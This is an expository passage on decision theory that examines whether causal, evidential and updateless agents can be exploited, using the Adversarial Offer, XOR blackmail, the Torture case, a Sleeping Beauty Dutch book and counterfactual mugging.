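*Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (Ahmed 2018) attributes such losses to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering. While an agent is choosing an act, CDT ignores what the act indicates but does not cause. CDT does take that evidence into account in her next decision, and a sequence of choices can exploit the change.

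### Can the buyer be unpredictable?

A causalist's best defence would be to show that nobody can set these cases up. If the seller in the Adversarial Offer cannot predict the buyer's choice better than chance, the buyer makes money from her. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that people are predictable even when it hurts them. Most people follow patterns in rock-paper-scissors, where players benefit from being unpredictable. An online program that exploits those patterns had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic computer program is perfectly predictable to a seller who has read its source code. A causalist could say that such a program does not truly follow CDT, but would then have to say the same of any predictable agent.

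Even if the buyer has a coin, CDT gives him no positive reason to toss it, because a coin toss is never better than the better of the two boxes. He can toss it only if he considers the boxes equally good, and then he could just as well break the tie by a predictable rule, such as alphabetical order. If the seller always adds a cent to box 1, there may be no tie to break. A policy of tossing coins also wouldn't protect him from every seller. A seller could watch him and empty both boxes if he tossed a coin. Tossing would then cause him to lose the prize, so under CDT he would choose a box without tossing and be predictable again.

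Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that a simpler scheme, in which the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she *predicts* a coin toss, can fail. The buyer may suspect that she has predicted a toss and that both boxes are empty, in which case CDT tells him to keep his dollar. Their argument that a causalist will buy requires him to be sure that at least one box has money in it. They suggest that she could raise the prize to make up for his suspicion, though this complicates the scheme.

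In Ahmed's own coin case, Dicing with Death, the agent can pay to use a randomising device against Death, who predicts what she will do. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends CDT by questioning both Death's predictive powers and the role of the device.

Neal argues that a careful causalist would be unpredictable without any device. In Ahmed's original insurance problem, the agent takes one box or two, then has to bet on whether the predictor was right. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. If she leans towards one plan for the two stages, her leaning is evidence about the prediction that makes another plan look better, and when she leans towards that one, the first looks better again. Neal imagines that she records her current choice by pressing a button, and that a hidden timer will make it final at a moment she cannot anticipate. She keeps switching, spending about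 half the time on each option, so her final choice is effectively random. Neal thinks only a detailed simulation of her mind could predict it with even 80% accuracy, because the predictor would have to foresee every passing thought and fidget.

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer is in a similar position, because leaning towards either box makes the other look better. If Neal's argument applies here too, a patient human causalist would be as unpredictable as a coin toss. However, the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance, and people playing rock-paper-scissors are predictable even though they have every reason not to be. This doesn't refute Neal, since those players don't deliberate for hours. But his argument doesn't show that a program would be unpredictable to a seller who can run its code. In the insurance problem, the argument also depends on the agent choosing a plan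 for both stages at once. Neal grants that if she chooses stage by stage and foresees her own bet, her decision apparently becomes stable.

### Can the causalist accept the loss?

A causalist might concede that the cases are possible but say that CDT was never meant for them. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to complaining that a car was tested underwater. They admit they have little to say to anyone who makes this reply, but they doubt that many will, since the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. People would also still need a theory for predictable agents such as computer programs.

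Weatherson offers a more substantial reason for discounting the results: for almost any two theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer partly agree, since somebody could hand out money only to the followers of one theory and leave everyone else poorer by comparison. But nobody in that case gives up money they could have kept, which is why Oesterheld and Conitzer insist that the loss be voluntary.

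Another response is to accept the loss but deny that it reveals anything irrational. Philosophers disagree about how much Dutch books prove in general, though causalists who reject them lose one of the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility. In the two-day version, causalists can also defend the shift in CDT's recommendation. CDT's recommendation already changes after the prediction is made in Newcomb's problem, and EDT's changes after the agent looks into transparent boxes, so evidentialists can hardly object to the shift itself.

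Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in each of those examples, something happens in between that explains the change. The causalist loses her influence over the prediction when the predictor examines her, and the evidentialist's choice stops being evidence about what is in the boxes when she looks inside. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing new about it. He values the purchase differently on Tuesday only because it is now a present act rather than a future one.

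Some philosophers think this difference is enough. Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book, that an agent controls only what she does now and should treat her later acts like somebody else's. Two defectors in a prisoner's dilemma would both have been better off if both had cooperated, but that does not show that either chose badly, because neither could bring about mutual cooperation alone. Spencer defends the causalist in the insurance problem in the same way, although he rejects CDT. His version replaces the lesion with boxes. One sequence of choices is sure to gain $25, but a causalist may follow another that is sure to lose $15. If she initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely, her earlier self does better by taking both boxes, however her later self bets. Her later self does better by betting on the predictor,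 whichever boxes she took. Spencer thinks both choices are rational and the combined loss is unfortunate.

He does not think this helps in the case of the two rooms. If A and B seem equally likely to hold the $100, the earlier and later selves both prefer every plan for Room 2 to the $35, because each box is worth $50 and the envelope $40. They therefore have no conflict for a prisoner's dilemma to explain. The two-day offer has the same structure. By the probabilities the buyer has before he acts, buying the better box is worth at least $0.50, refusing everything is worth $0 and opting out is worth −$0.20. The buyer's Monday and Tuesday selves agree on that order, yet he opts out.

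Evidentialists may not be able to use inconsistency over time as an argument against CDT. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions that imply CDT and EDT are inconsistent over time also imply this of every other theory that satisfies a pair of attractive postulates. That weakens the two-day version as a reason for changing theories, but it doesn't weaken the original Adversarial Offer, where the buyer makes a single decision and could have kept his dollar.

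### Can CDT be repaired?

A causalist who wants to avoid the loss can try to change the theory while keeping its advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One proposal is to choose whole policies. On Monday the buyer has four: opt out, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything beats opting out by $0.20 in every case, so a buyer who follows on Tuesday the policy he would have committed to on Monday never pays to cancel the sale. This avoids the Dutch book, but he still buys a box in the one-day offer because there is no earlier decision.

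Choosing policies also leads to a strange result in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces the boxes. If she follows the policy she would have chosen at her first decision, she one-boxes, because committing to one-boxing on Thursday would have affected the scan. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision comes after the scan, and she takes both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that any causalist will want her choice of boxes to depend on whether she earlier had a decision to make about a peppermint. They also ask which policy applies if the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay from their joint account. She shares his beliefs and his decision theory, but the policy she would choose is not obviously his.

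Imprecise probabilities do better in the one-day offer. A buyer who has no idea what the seller predicted might consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Both boxes then look like bad buys, and he walks away. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that is worth $1,000 more on every set. But by refusing both of the seller's boxes, he violates a principle that many people find plausible, that a rational person should be willing to take one side or the other of a bet at such good odds. Buying box 1 and buying box 2 are roughly opposite bets, because whenever one box is empty the other is full. Oesterheld and Conitzer, who call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, name using imprecise probabilities as one of the substantial changes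 that could rescue the theory.

An older idea is to require that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best on CDT once the agent expects to make it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem meets this requirement, but in the Adversarial Offer, taking either box or neither fails it. If the buyer will take box 1, box 2 probably has the money, and vice versa. If he will take neither, both boxes probably have it. Choosing a box by an unpredictable coin toss would be ratifiable and would earn him $0.50 on average, but not if the seller leaves both boxes empty when she predicts a toss.

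In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz develops this idea into what is probably the most direct causalist answer since 2021. He rejects the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack, because it lets the buyer use the probabilities he had before deliberating. On Schwarz's version, an option is rational only if it has the highest expected utility at the moment of choice, when the buyer's beliefs already reflect what he is about to do. The buyer then cannot rationally buy either box or refuse both, so he should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit. He should then keep his $0.20 on Monday, and he will do better than someone who follows EDT.

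If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, no choice is stable and neither is indecision. Schwarz suspects that refusing both boxes is still better than buying one, though he would understand someone who held that rationality gives no guidance here. Paying the $0.20 would then be a sensible precaution for someone who knows he is inclined to do something stupid on Tuesday. Schwarz says that CDT doesn't recommend a series of choices that adds up to a sure loss in either case. This answers the charge that CDT recommends losing money, but when the seller can foresee everything, it does so by leaving the buyer without advice from CDT on what to do.

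Schwarz's version also handles the insurance problem. When several choices are stable, he favours the best of them. In Ahmed's original case, that means taking one box and betting on the predictor, for an expected total of nearly $125. By the same reasoning, the agent in the lesion version abstains and bets, and avoids the sure loss.

He finds one of Gallow's cases harder. An agent chooses one of three boxes, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one: A for B, B for C, or C for A. A reliable predictor has filled the boxes based on which one it expects her to end up with.

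| Predicted final box | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

Suppose she has taken A. If she is about to keep it, the predictor has probably foreseen that, so B holds $100 and she would gain $40 by swapping. If she is about to swap, he has probably foreseen that too, so A holds a $100 debt and B is empty, and she is still $40 better off swapping. Swapping is therefore ratifiable, and she would prefer it even if she were undecided. If the predictor is infallible, she pays $60 for an empty box every time. A follower of EDT keeps her first box and breaks even.

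Schwarz replies that the setup favours evidentialists, just as causalists do when asked why they aren't rich. The predictor puts a debt in the first box of anyone who will swap, but leaves nothing worse than an empty box for anyone who will not. However, both agents had the same three boxes to choose from at the start, and this causalist loses $60, unlike the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, who loses nothing.

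## Does XOR blackmail exploit evidential decision theorists?

A follower of EDT turns down the Adversarial Offer because she treats buying a box as evidence that the box is empty. The same habit can cost her money when somebody arranges for an act to be evidence of good luck that it does nothing to bring about. The standard example is XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as follows. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether it is true. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out, and also predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these two statements is true:

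- She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay.

He explains all this in the letter. ("XOR", short for "exclusive or", is the logical term for "exactly one of the two".) Suppose for simplicity that his predictions are never wrong. Should she pay when the letter arrives?

Under EDT she should pay. Given that she has the letter, she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses, so paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000. Under CDT she should refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. If p is her probability that she has them, the expected cost is p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if she pays and p × $1,000,000 if she refuses.

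A follower of FDT also refuses. She thinks the output of her decision procedure affects when the predictor writes to her, but not whether she has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference from CDT by imagining two people who have termites and refused to pay, and asking each what would have happened if they had paid. The follower of CDT answers that he would have had the same letter and the same termites, and been $1,000 poorer. That could only happen if an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The follower of FDT answers that if she had paid, the predictor would never have sent the letter.

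### A letter without a threat

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* introduced the problem as "Evidential Blackmail". Soares and Fallenstein imagined an AI system that trades on the stock market and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the system perfectly by reading its source code finds out whether there is a scandal. He then decides whether to send a message asking for $100 million, using the same rule as the termite letter. Under EDT the system pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But before the message came, the expected cost of the scandal was only 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000. There is usually no scandal, and whenever there is none, the researcher collects $100 million.

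Neither version is blackmail in the usual sense, because nobody makes a threat. The predictor didn't put the termites in the house and will do nothing to the owner if she refuses, and her money doesn't get rid of them. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more ordinary case, Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to herself and her victim, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Paying prevents the damage, so followers of CDT and EDT both pay, and only the follower of FDT refuses. With the termite letter, only the follower of EDT pays.

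The letter can even be useful to someone who predictably refuses to pay. She gets it only if her house has termites, so she learns about them without paying for an inspection.

### Which households should be compared?

Suppose that one house in a hundred has termites, every owner has heard the rumour, and the predictor applies his rule to all of them. The outcomes depend on what each owner would do if they received a letter.

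| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Payers lose an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and refusers lose an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A policy of paying therefore costs an extra $990 per household on average, which goes to the predictor. Soares and Levinstein (2017) also point out in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that being willing to pay such people does not change how often anyone gets termites. They consider the case a decisive objection to EDT.

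Among people who receive a letter, however, every payer has lost $1,000 and every refuser has lost $1,000,000. A recipient who looked to past cases for guidance would find that every payer did far better than every refuser.

An evidentialist has a principled reason to prefer this second comparison. A household that got no letter has different evidence and nothing to decide, so it doesn't face the same choice under the rule that Erica uses in Gallow's dialogue. The comparison should then include only recipients, and "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" becomes a challenge to those who refuse to pay.

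The obvious objection is that the letter's recipients are a biased sample, because it goes to the 99% of payers who don't have termites but only to the 1% of refusers who do. Similarly, if a hospital admits insured people for check-ups but uninsured people only when they are dying, its insured patients will be much healthier, yet nobody would advise a dying patient to buy insurance as a cure. The evidentialist can answer that a dying patient already knows she is dying, so she learns nothing new by buying insurance. The homeowner who receives the letter doesn't know whether she has termites, but she can be certain that she has none if she pays and that she has them if she refuses.

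The critic can also point out that the follower of EDT wants to pay once the letter arrives, but would have preferred beforehand to have a policy of refusing. Before any letter arrives, her policy is no evidence about termites, since the chance of them is 1% either way. She therefore prefers refusing, which costs $10,000 on average, to paying, which costs $10,990. She would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse, or to have someone throw the predictor's letters away unopened. The AI system in the original version would pay up to $99.6 million for the same protection.

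This shows that she fails the precommitment standard, but so does a causalist in Newcomb's problem, who would pay a great deal beforehand to become a one-boxer and then takes both boxes. If he defends taking both boxes by saying that a choice can be rational even if one would have precommitted to avoid it, he can't fault the evidentialist for failing the same standard. He has to argue instead that paying leaves her $1,000 poorer whether or not she has termites. That argument assumes something evidentialists deny, that one should hold the presence or absence of termites fixed when comparing the options, as he does with the contents of the opaque box.

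FDT's defenders can apply the precommitment standard to both problems without contradicting themselves. Their appeal to dominance, the principle that one shouldn't choose an option that does worse in every case, is weaker. Soares and Levinstein conclude that refusing "dominates", because paying costs the homeowner an extra $1,000 whether or not there are termites. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue elsewhere that each theory has its own notion of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed, so dominance cannot settle which theory is right. An evidentialist can use that argument to dismiss the appeal to dominance here.

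Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the blackmailer takes money from people, but it is less clear whether this is a voluntary loss. A payer has no termites, so a causalist says she could have kept her $1,000 and lost nothing. The evidentialist replies that if the predictor is infallible, no recipient can both keep her money and have no termites. They agree about what happens to people who pay and people who refuse, but disagree about what would have happened to a payer if she had refused.

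The evidentialist's position is still uncomfortable because the possible loss is so large. The predictor can ask for any sum below $1,000,000, and a recipient who follows EDT will pay it. If he asks for $900,000, a policy of paying costs her $901,000 on average, compared with $10,000 for refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who can predict her well enough can reliably extract money from her. This scheme is not a money pump in the strict sense, because the predictor needs a new piece of uncertain bad news for each letter.

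The homeowner can refuse to pay without giving up evidential reasoning altogether. A follower of updateless EDT compares the policies of paying and refusing using the 1% chance that applied before the letter came, so she refuses, and she still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The homeowner pays because she treats her act as evidence and also conditions on the letter before comparing her options. A follower of CDT conditions on the letter too, but she doesn't treat her act as evidence, so she refuses.

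### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Before XOR blackmail, the usual case against EDT was the smoking lesion, in which a follower of EDT gives up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be bad news. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that she can already feel her craving, so lighting the cigarette adds nothing to the bad news. This reply became known as the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of the craving. To block it, the story has to make her uncertain about her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if she lives among followers of EDT, none of them smoke, so the correlation that frightens her should not exist. They think the problem is badly confused, that EDT's defenders can rightly complain of abuse, and that philosophers should abandon the problem.

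The tickle defence doesn't help with the letter, because the link between paying and having no termites depends on what the homeowner actually does, not on a desire she could notice first. She may know her own desires perfectly, and so know that she is the paying type, but given the letter, her paying still guarantees that she has no termites and her refusing still guarantees that she does. Casper argues more generally that neither the tickle defence nor a ratification requirement saves EDT when the bad decision is perfectly correlated with the good outcome.

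Paying is also ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to her once she has decided to do it. Paying would still be evidence of a sound house, and changing her mind at the last moment would be evidence of termites. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to stop her from paying is to make her certain that she will refuse, which leaves her with no probabilities conditional on paying. They agree with Joyce that a theory deserves little credit if its followers do well only after someone else has worked out the right act and convinced them that they will choose it.

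An evidential decision theorist would also pay a fallible predictor. Suppose he is right 99% of the time whatever the owner does, his mistakes are independent of the termites, and he now decides whether to send the letter by applying his rule to his prediction. If 1% of houses have termites, a recipient who pays has about a one-in-10,000 chance of having them, while one who refuses has a 50% chance. Her expected cost is about $1,100 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses. Even at 52% accuracy, her expected damage is nearly $1,600 higher if she refuses, so under EDT she still prefers to pay the $1,000.

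However, if the predictor is fallible, how he makes his predictions matters, and the tickle defence can return. If he only detects an inclination that the homeowner can feel herself, then she knows what he predicted. If he predicted that she would pay, the letter tells her that the house is sound, and she can keep her money. This reasoning fails with an infallible predictor, because his prediction matches what she finally does, even if that differs from her inclination.

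### Managing the news

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Its followers do things because they would be good news, even when they make nothing better, and he said the theory "commends the ostrich as rational". His example was Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about EDT but chose the wrong example, because other theories recommend taking one box for different reasons. A follower of FDT takes one box because she thinks her procedure's output influences the prediction. She may be wrong about that, but she is trying to affect the outcome rather than avoid bad news.

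Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the fault with a simpler choice, between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit the agent's brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she will then need a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her, and would leave her $900 down. So under EDT she takes the $1, which confirms her expectation. She forgoes $99, and this depends on her initial expectation, because if she had expected to take the $100, taking the $1 would have been the sign of a ray.

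Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case with no exotic predictor, in which the agent pays to tamper with the signal. In Torture, kidnappers toss a fair coin that John can't see. If it lands heads, they will free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before doing either, they put him through two rounds in which he sees a light. On heads, the light is green with 90% probability and red with 10%, and on tails these probabilities are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. After each decision, the kidnappers erase his memory of it, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

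If he doesn't pay, the red light is good evidence of tails, and his credence (his degree of belief) that they will torture him is 0.9. If he pays, the light may be red because he already paid to rig it. Either he sees red in both rounds, where the second red adds no evidence and the chance of torture is 90%, or he sees green and then red, which cancel out and leave it at 50%. His credence in torture is therefore strictly between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on how likely he thinks each round is. That is lower than if he refuses, so under EDT he pays as long as he cares enough about torture compared with a dollar. Followers of CDT and FDT keep the dollar, because nothing John does can change how the coin landed.

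Suppose there are 200 prisoners, 100 with heads and 100 with tails. If none of them pays, the tails prisoners see 180 red lights and the heads prisoners see 20, so 90% of the red lights come before torture. If they all pay, each group sees nine more, because the device shows red in nine second rounds where it would have shown green. The totals become 189 and 29, and the share falls to about 86.7%. The kidnappers still torture 100 prisoners, and they have collected $218. Paying has only added some misleading red lights, which make each red light slightly weaker evidence of torture.

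Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns its customers a day before each migraine. For an extra fee, it will also send false alarms, so that each warning is less worrying. Nobody should pay for that, and a follower of EDT wouldn't. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that they had paid for false alarms, because this warning might then be one of them. John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid before.

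The evidentialist has a weaker defence here than she had in the letter case. Letter recipients who paid ended up richer than those who refused. But among prisoners who see red at least once, payers and refusers are tortured equally often, and the payers have less money. The comparison favours paying only if one counts red lights instead of people. She also cannot say that John is protecting himself from a later mistake, as she could when she paid not to look into the opaque box in Viewcomb, because no later choice of John's depends on whether he rigs the light.

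### Does a red light tell John anything new?

The most serious objection to the Torture case concerns John's credences, not his decision theory. Some philosophers accept the Relevance Limiting Thesis, which says that what someone learns about his own position in time, such as "I am seeing red now", should change his beliefs about the world only through what it implies about the world as a whole. On this view, John learns only that he sees red at least once. The probability of that is 99% on tails and 19% on heads, so his credence in torture is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.19), or about 0.84. Paying doesn't change this credence, since he has to see red before he can pay, so a follower of EDT who accepts the thesis keeps his dollar.

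Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the thesis invalidates their original argument, but they say that most philosophers reject the thesis. One reason is that it implies John could learn nothing from the lights if the kidnappers changed the signals, because he would be certain to see both colours however the coin landed. They would only have to replace each green light with the sequence green, green, red and each red light with green, red, red.

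They can make their argument without rejecting the thesis, though, by changing the case so that the thesis doesn't apply. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. When he sees a dim red light, he can rule out every sequence without one, and according to Isaacs and Levinstein all the major views about such beliefs agree on the calculation. His credence in torture is about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't, which matches the count of red lights, so he pays under EDT.

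Isaacs and Levinstein reply to two further ways of avoiding their conclusion. If someone objects that losing one's memory is a failure of rationality, they replace John's later self with a twin who is sure to choose as he does. A ratification requirement would plausibly stop John from paying, but they are sceptical of such requirements because some of them sometimes forbid every available act. They also acknowledge Ahmed's view that an ostrich-like theory would recommend changing beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. They don't insist on the term "ostrich-like", because John has paid for nothing whether or not it applies.

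### A sure loss for Sleeping Beauty

A Dutch book would avoid the argument over which people, or which moments, to compare. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs one from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only; if it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. The puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, since she already knew that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" say 1/3, since over many repetitions only a third of the wakings follow heads.

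EDT entered this debate as a way to protect halfers from a Dutch book that Christopher Hitchcock devised in 2004. On Sunday the bookie sells Beauty a bet that costs $15 and pays $30 on tails, and at each waking he sells her one that costs $10 and pays $20 on heads. A halfer considers each bet fair because she gives heads and tails equal odds, but she loses $5 whichever way the coin lands, because on tails she buys the second bet twice. A halfer who follows EDT avoids this loss by declining the waking bet. She reasons that if the coin landed tails, accepting now means accepting on both days, so the bet gains her $10 on heads and loses her $20 on tails. Rachael Briggs later proved that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are both safe from Dutch books in puzzles like this one. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) still relies on this reasoning to defend the halfer position,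 and argues that CDT is unsuitable for the puzzle.

Conitzer noticed that Briggs's proof assumes Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. In his version she always wakes twice, in coloured rooms, and again forgets Monday by Tuesday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's, so that black follows white and white follows black. The bookie offers two bets, in units that Conitzer leaves open and that can stand for dollars:

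- Before the experiment, a bet that costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey".
- In every white or black room, but never in a grey one, a bet that costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin lands "opposite".

If she accepts every offer, she loses $2 in all cases.

| | "Grey" | "Opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +$22 | −$20 |
| Second bet | −$24 (bought once) | +$18 (bought twice) |
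| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Everyone accepts the first bet, which has an even chance of paying $42 and so is worth $21. Now suppose she wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Conitzer thinks halfers and thirders should agree that each possibility has probability 1/3, so the chance of "opposite" is 2/3. A follower of CDT values the second bet at $22 (2/3 × $33), which is less than its price, and refuses it.

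A follower of EDT also considers what her choice in a white room indicates about her choice in a black one. The rooms and the bets are symmetrical, so if she accepts in white, she presumably accepts in black. If the coin landed "opposite", she buys the bet twice and gains $18. If it landed "grey", she buys it once and loses $24. Her expected gain is 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she accepts, and by the same reasoning she accepts in a black room. She is then certain to lose money, although she could have refused every bet and lost nothing.

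The bet looks good to her because of a biased sample, much as paying looks good if you look only at the people who receive the predictor's letter. In the white room, she counts what she would gain by also accepting in a black room. Accepting in a black room costs her money only when a grey room follows, and being in a white room rules that sequence out. Before the experiment, she would have included that sequence and seen that buying the second bet whenever the bookie offers it loses $3 on average.

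Conitzer explains how this fits with Briggs's result from the point of view of a thirder who follows CDT. On this view, EDT wrongly counts the effects of one act several times, and halfers wrongly give no extra weight to worlds with several wakings. In the ordinary puzzle these mistakes cancel exactly. In the coloured rooms, Beauty can tell her situations apart, so halfers and thirders assign the same probabilities. But the situations are still alike enough for her choices to match, so EDT's mistake remains and nothing cancels it.

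An evidentialist could escape by denying that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one, but Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If Kim is kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a reason the side should matter. Conitzer could also add to the story a brain examination showing that the room's colour doesn't influence Beauty's decisions. Beauty only needs to be 99% confident, not certain, that her choices in the two rooms match.

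The bookie also doesn't need to know more than Beauty does. He only has to see the colour of the room, which she sees too. Even if he went through the whole experiment beside her, losing his memory when she does, and told her his entire plan at the start, she would still buy the bets.

The loss doesn't require amnesia. Conitzer replaces the single Beauty with two who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes whenever the original would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. They can't communicate, and each assumes that the other will choose as she does. Together they lose the same $2 as the original. He grants that the prisoner's dilemma gives some reason to doubt that Dutch books can be applied to more than one person, but the two Beauties, unlike the prisoners, want the same thing.

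Conitzer calls the result a serious blow to EDT, but it applies only where an act is evidence about the agent's own choices at other times or about the choices of someone like her. An evidentialist might try to keep her theory only for cases the result doesn't cover, where the act is evidence about a lesion or a demon's decision, although Conitzer is unsure whether anyone could state such a restricted theory coherently. The evidentialist could instead follow the plan that looked best on Sunday, which is to take the first bet and refuse the second in every room, for an average gain of $1. If she adopted that as a general rule, she would keep her money when the predictor's letter came or John's red light went on, but she would also have to leave the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full.

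## Are updateless agents exploited by counterfactual muggers?

An updateless agent throws the termite letter away, because a policy of paying costs more on average than a policy of refusing. In other cases, choosing by policy makes her hand over money for nothing. The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tells the agent that he has just tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so he asks her for $100, which she is free to refuse. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would pay on tails.

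Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the toss, so she could not have signed a contract beforehand that penalized refusing. She will never meet Omega again. He adds that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, the coin lands the same way in nearly all worlds, so almost no other version of her collects the $10,000.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying loses $100 for certain and refusing loses nothing. According to the *Counterfactual mugging* entry in LessWrong's old wiki, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse, while an updateless agent pays. A follower of EDT already knows how the coin landed, so paying can't be evidence that she will get the $10,000. A follower of FDT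 pays because she doesn't condition on having heard "tails" when she compares the outputs "pay" and "refuse". Heads therefore keeps its 50% chance, and if the coin lands heads, Omega's prediction depends on her output.

The disagreement is clearest when the offer comes only once. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega made such offers regularly. A follower of CDT might also pay in that case, because paying today could improve her chance of receiving $10,000 next time.

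### Does anyone profit from the payer?

By the act-time standard, paying is a voluntary loss, because the agent could keep her $100 and lose nothing. But an honest mugger doesn't profit from agents like her. If he tosses his coin for 1,000 payers, he can expect to collect $50,000 from the 500 who get tails and give $5,000,000 to the 500 who get heads. He loses an average of $4,950 per payer and nothing on refusers.

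The mugger can't expect to profit from an updateless agent by changing the terms. Suppose he asks for *a* dollars on tails and gives *b* dollars on heads. An updateless agent pays only if *b* is greater than *a*, and then the mugger's average profit from her, (*a* − *b*)/2, is negative. Since her gains are his losses and they agree on the coin's odds, he should expect to lose money on any terms she accepts. By contrast, the seller in the Adversarial Offer and the writer of the termite letter both expect to make money from the people who pay them.

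It is also hard to construct a Dutch book against an updateless agent. Refusing every offer is one of the policies she considers, and if refusing costs nothing, it is better than any policy that is certain to lose money. This protects her only if she allowed for the offers in advance and uses a single set of probabilities for all of them.

The updateless agent's $100 therefore resembles the stake in a good bet that she happened to lose, and Casper even treats refusing to pay Omega as the failure. But a gambler owes her stake because she agreed to the terms before she knew the result. This agent never agreed to a bet, and she learned the terms and the result together.

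A commenter on Nesov's post tried to make paying Omega seem natural by comparing it to a lottery. Tickets cost $100, the prize is $10,000, and only two tickets are left. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Some readers agreed that you owe him the money, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that he might have given you the winnings whether or not you would have repaid him. You have no friendship with Omega, and he gives the prize only to people who would pay.

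### When the mugger is lying

Anyone can repeat Omega's speech, and one commenter told every reader of Nesov's post that a coin had landed tails and that they each owed $100. Another replied, "I don't believe you." As *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* points out, the 0.5 in the calculation comes from Omega's claim that he tossed a fair coin. If he tossed no coin, there was never any chance of receiving $10,000.

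How much honesty does an updateless agent need before she pays? Suppose that a fraction h of the people who run this scheme are honest and accurate, and that the rest ask for $100 every time and never give anybody anything. If she can't tell them apart, a policy of paying is worth

h × $4,950 − (1 − h) × $100,

which is positive when h is above about 2%. At 5%, she gains an average of $152.50 per encounter, although most of the people she deals with are crooks. If she believes the figure is 5% and it is really 0.1%, she loses an average of about $95 each time, and the crooks do profit from her.

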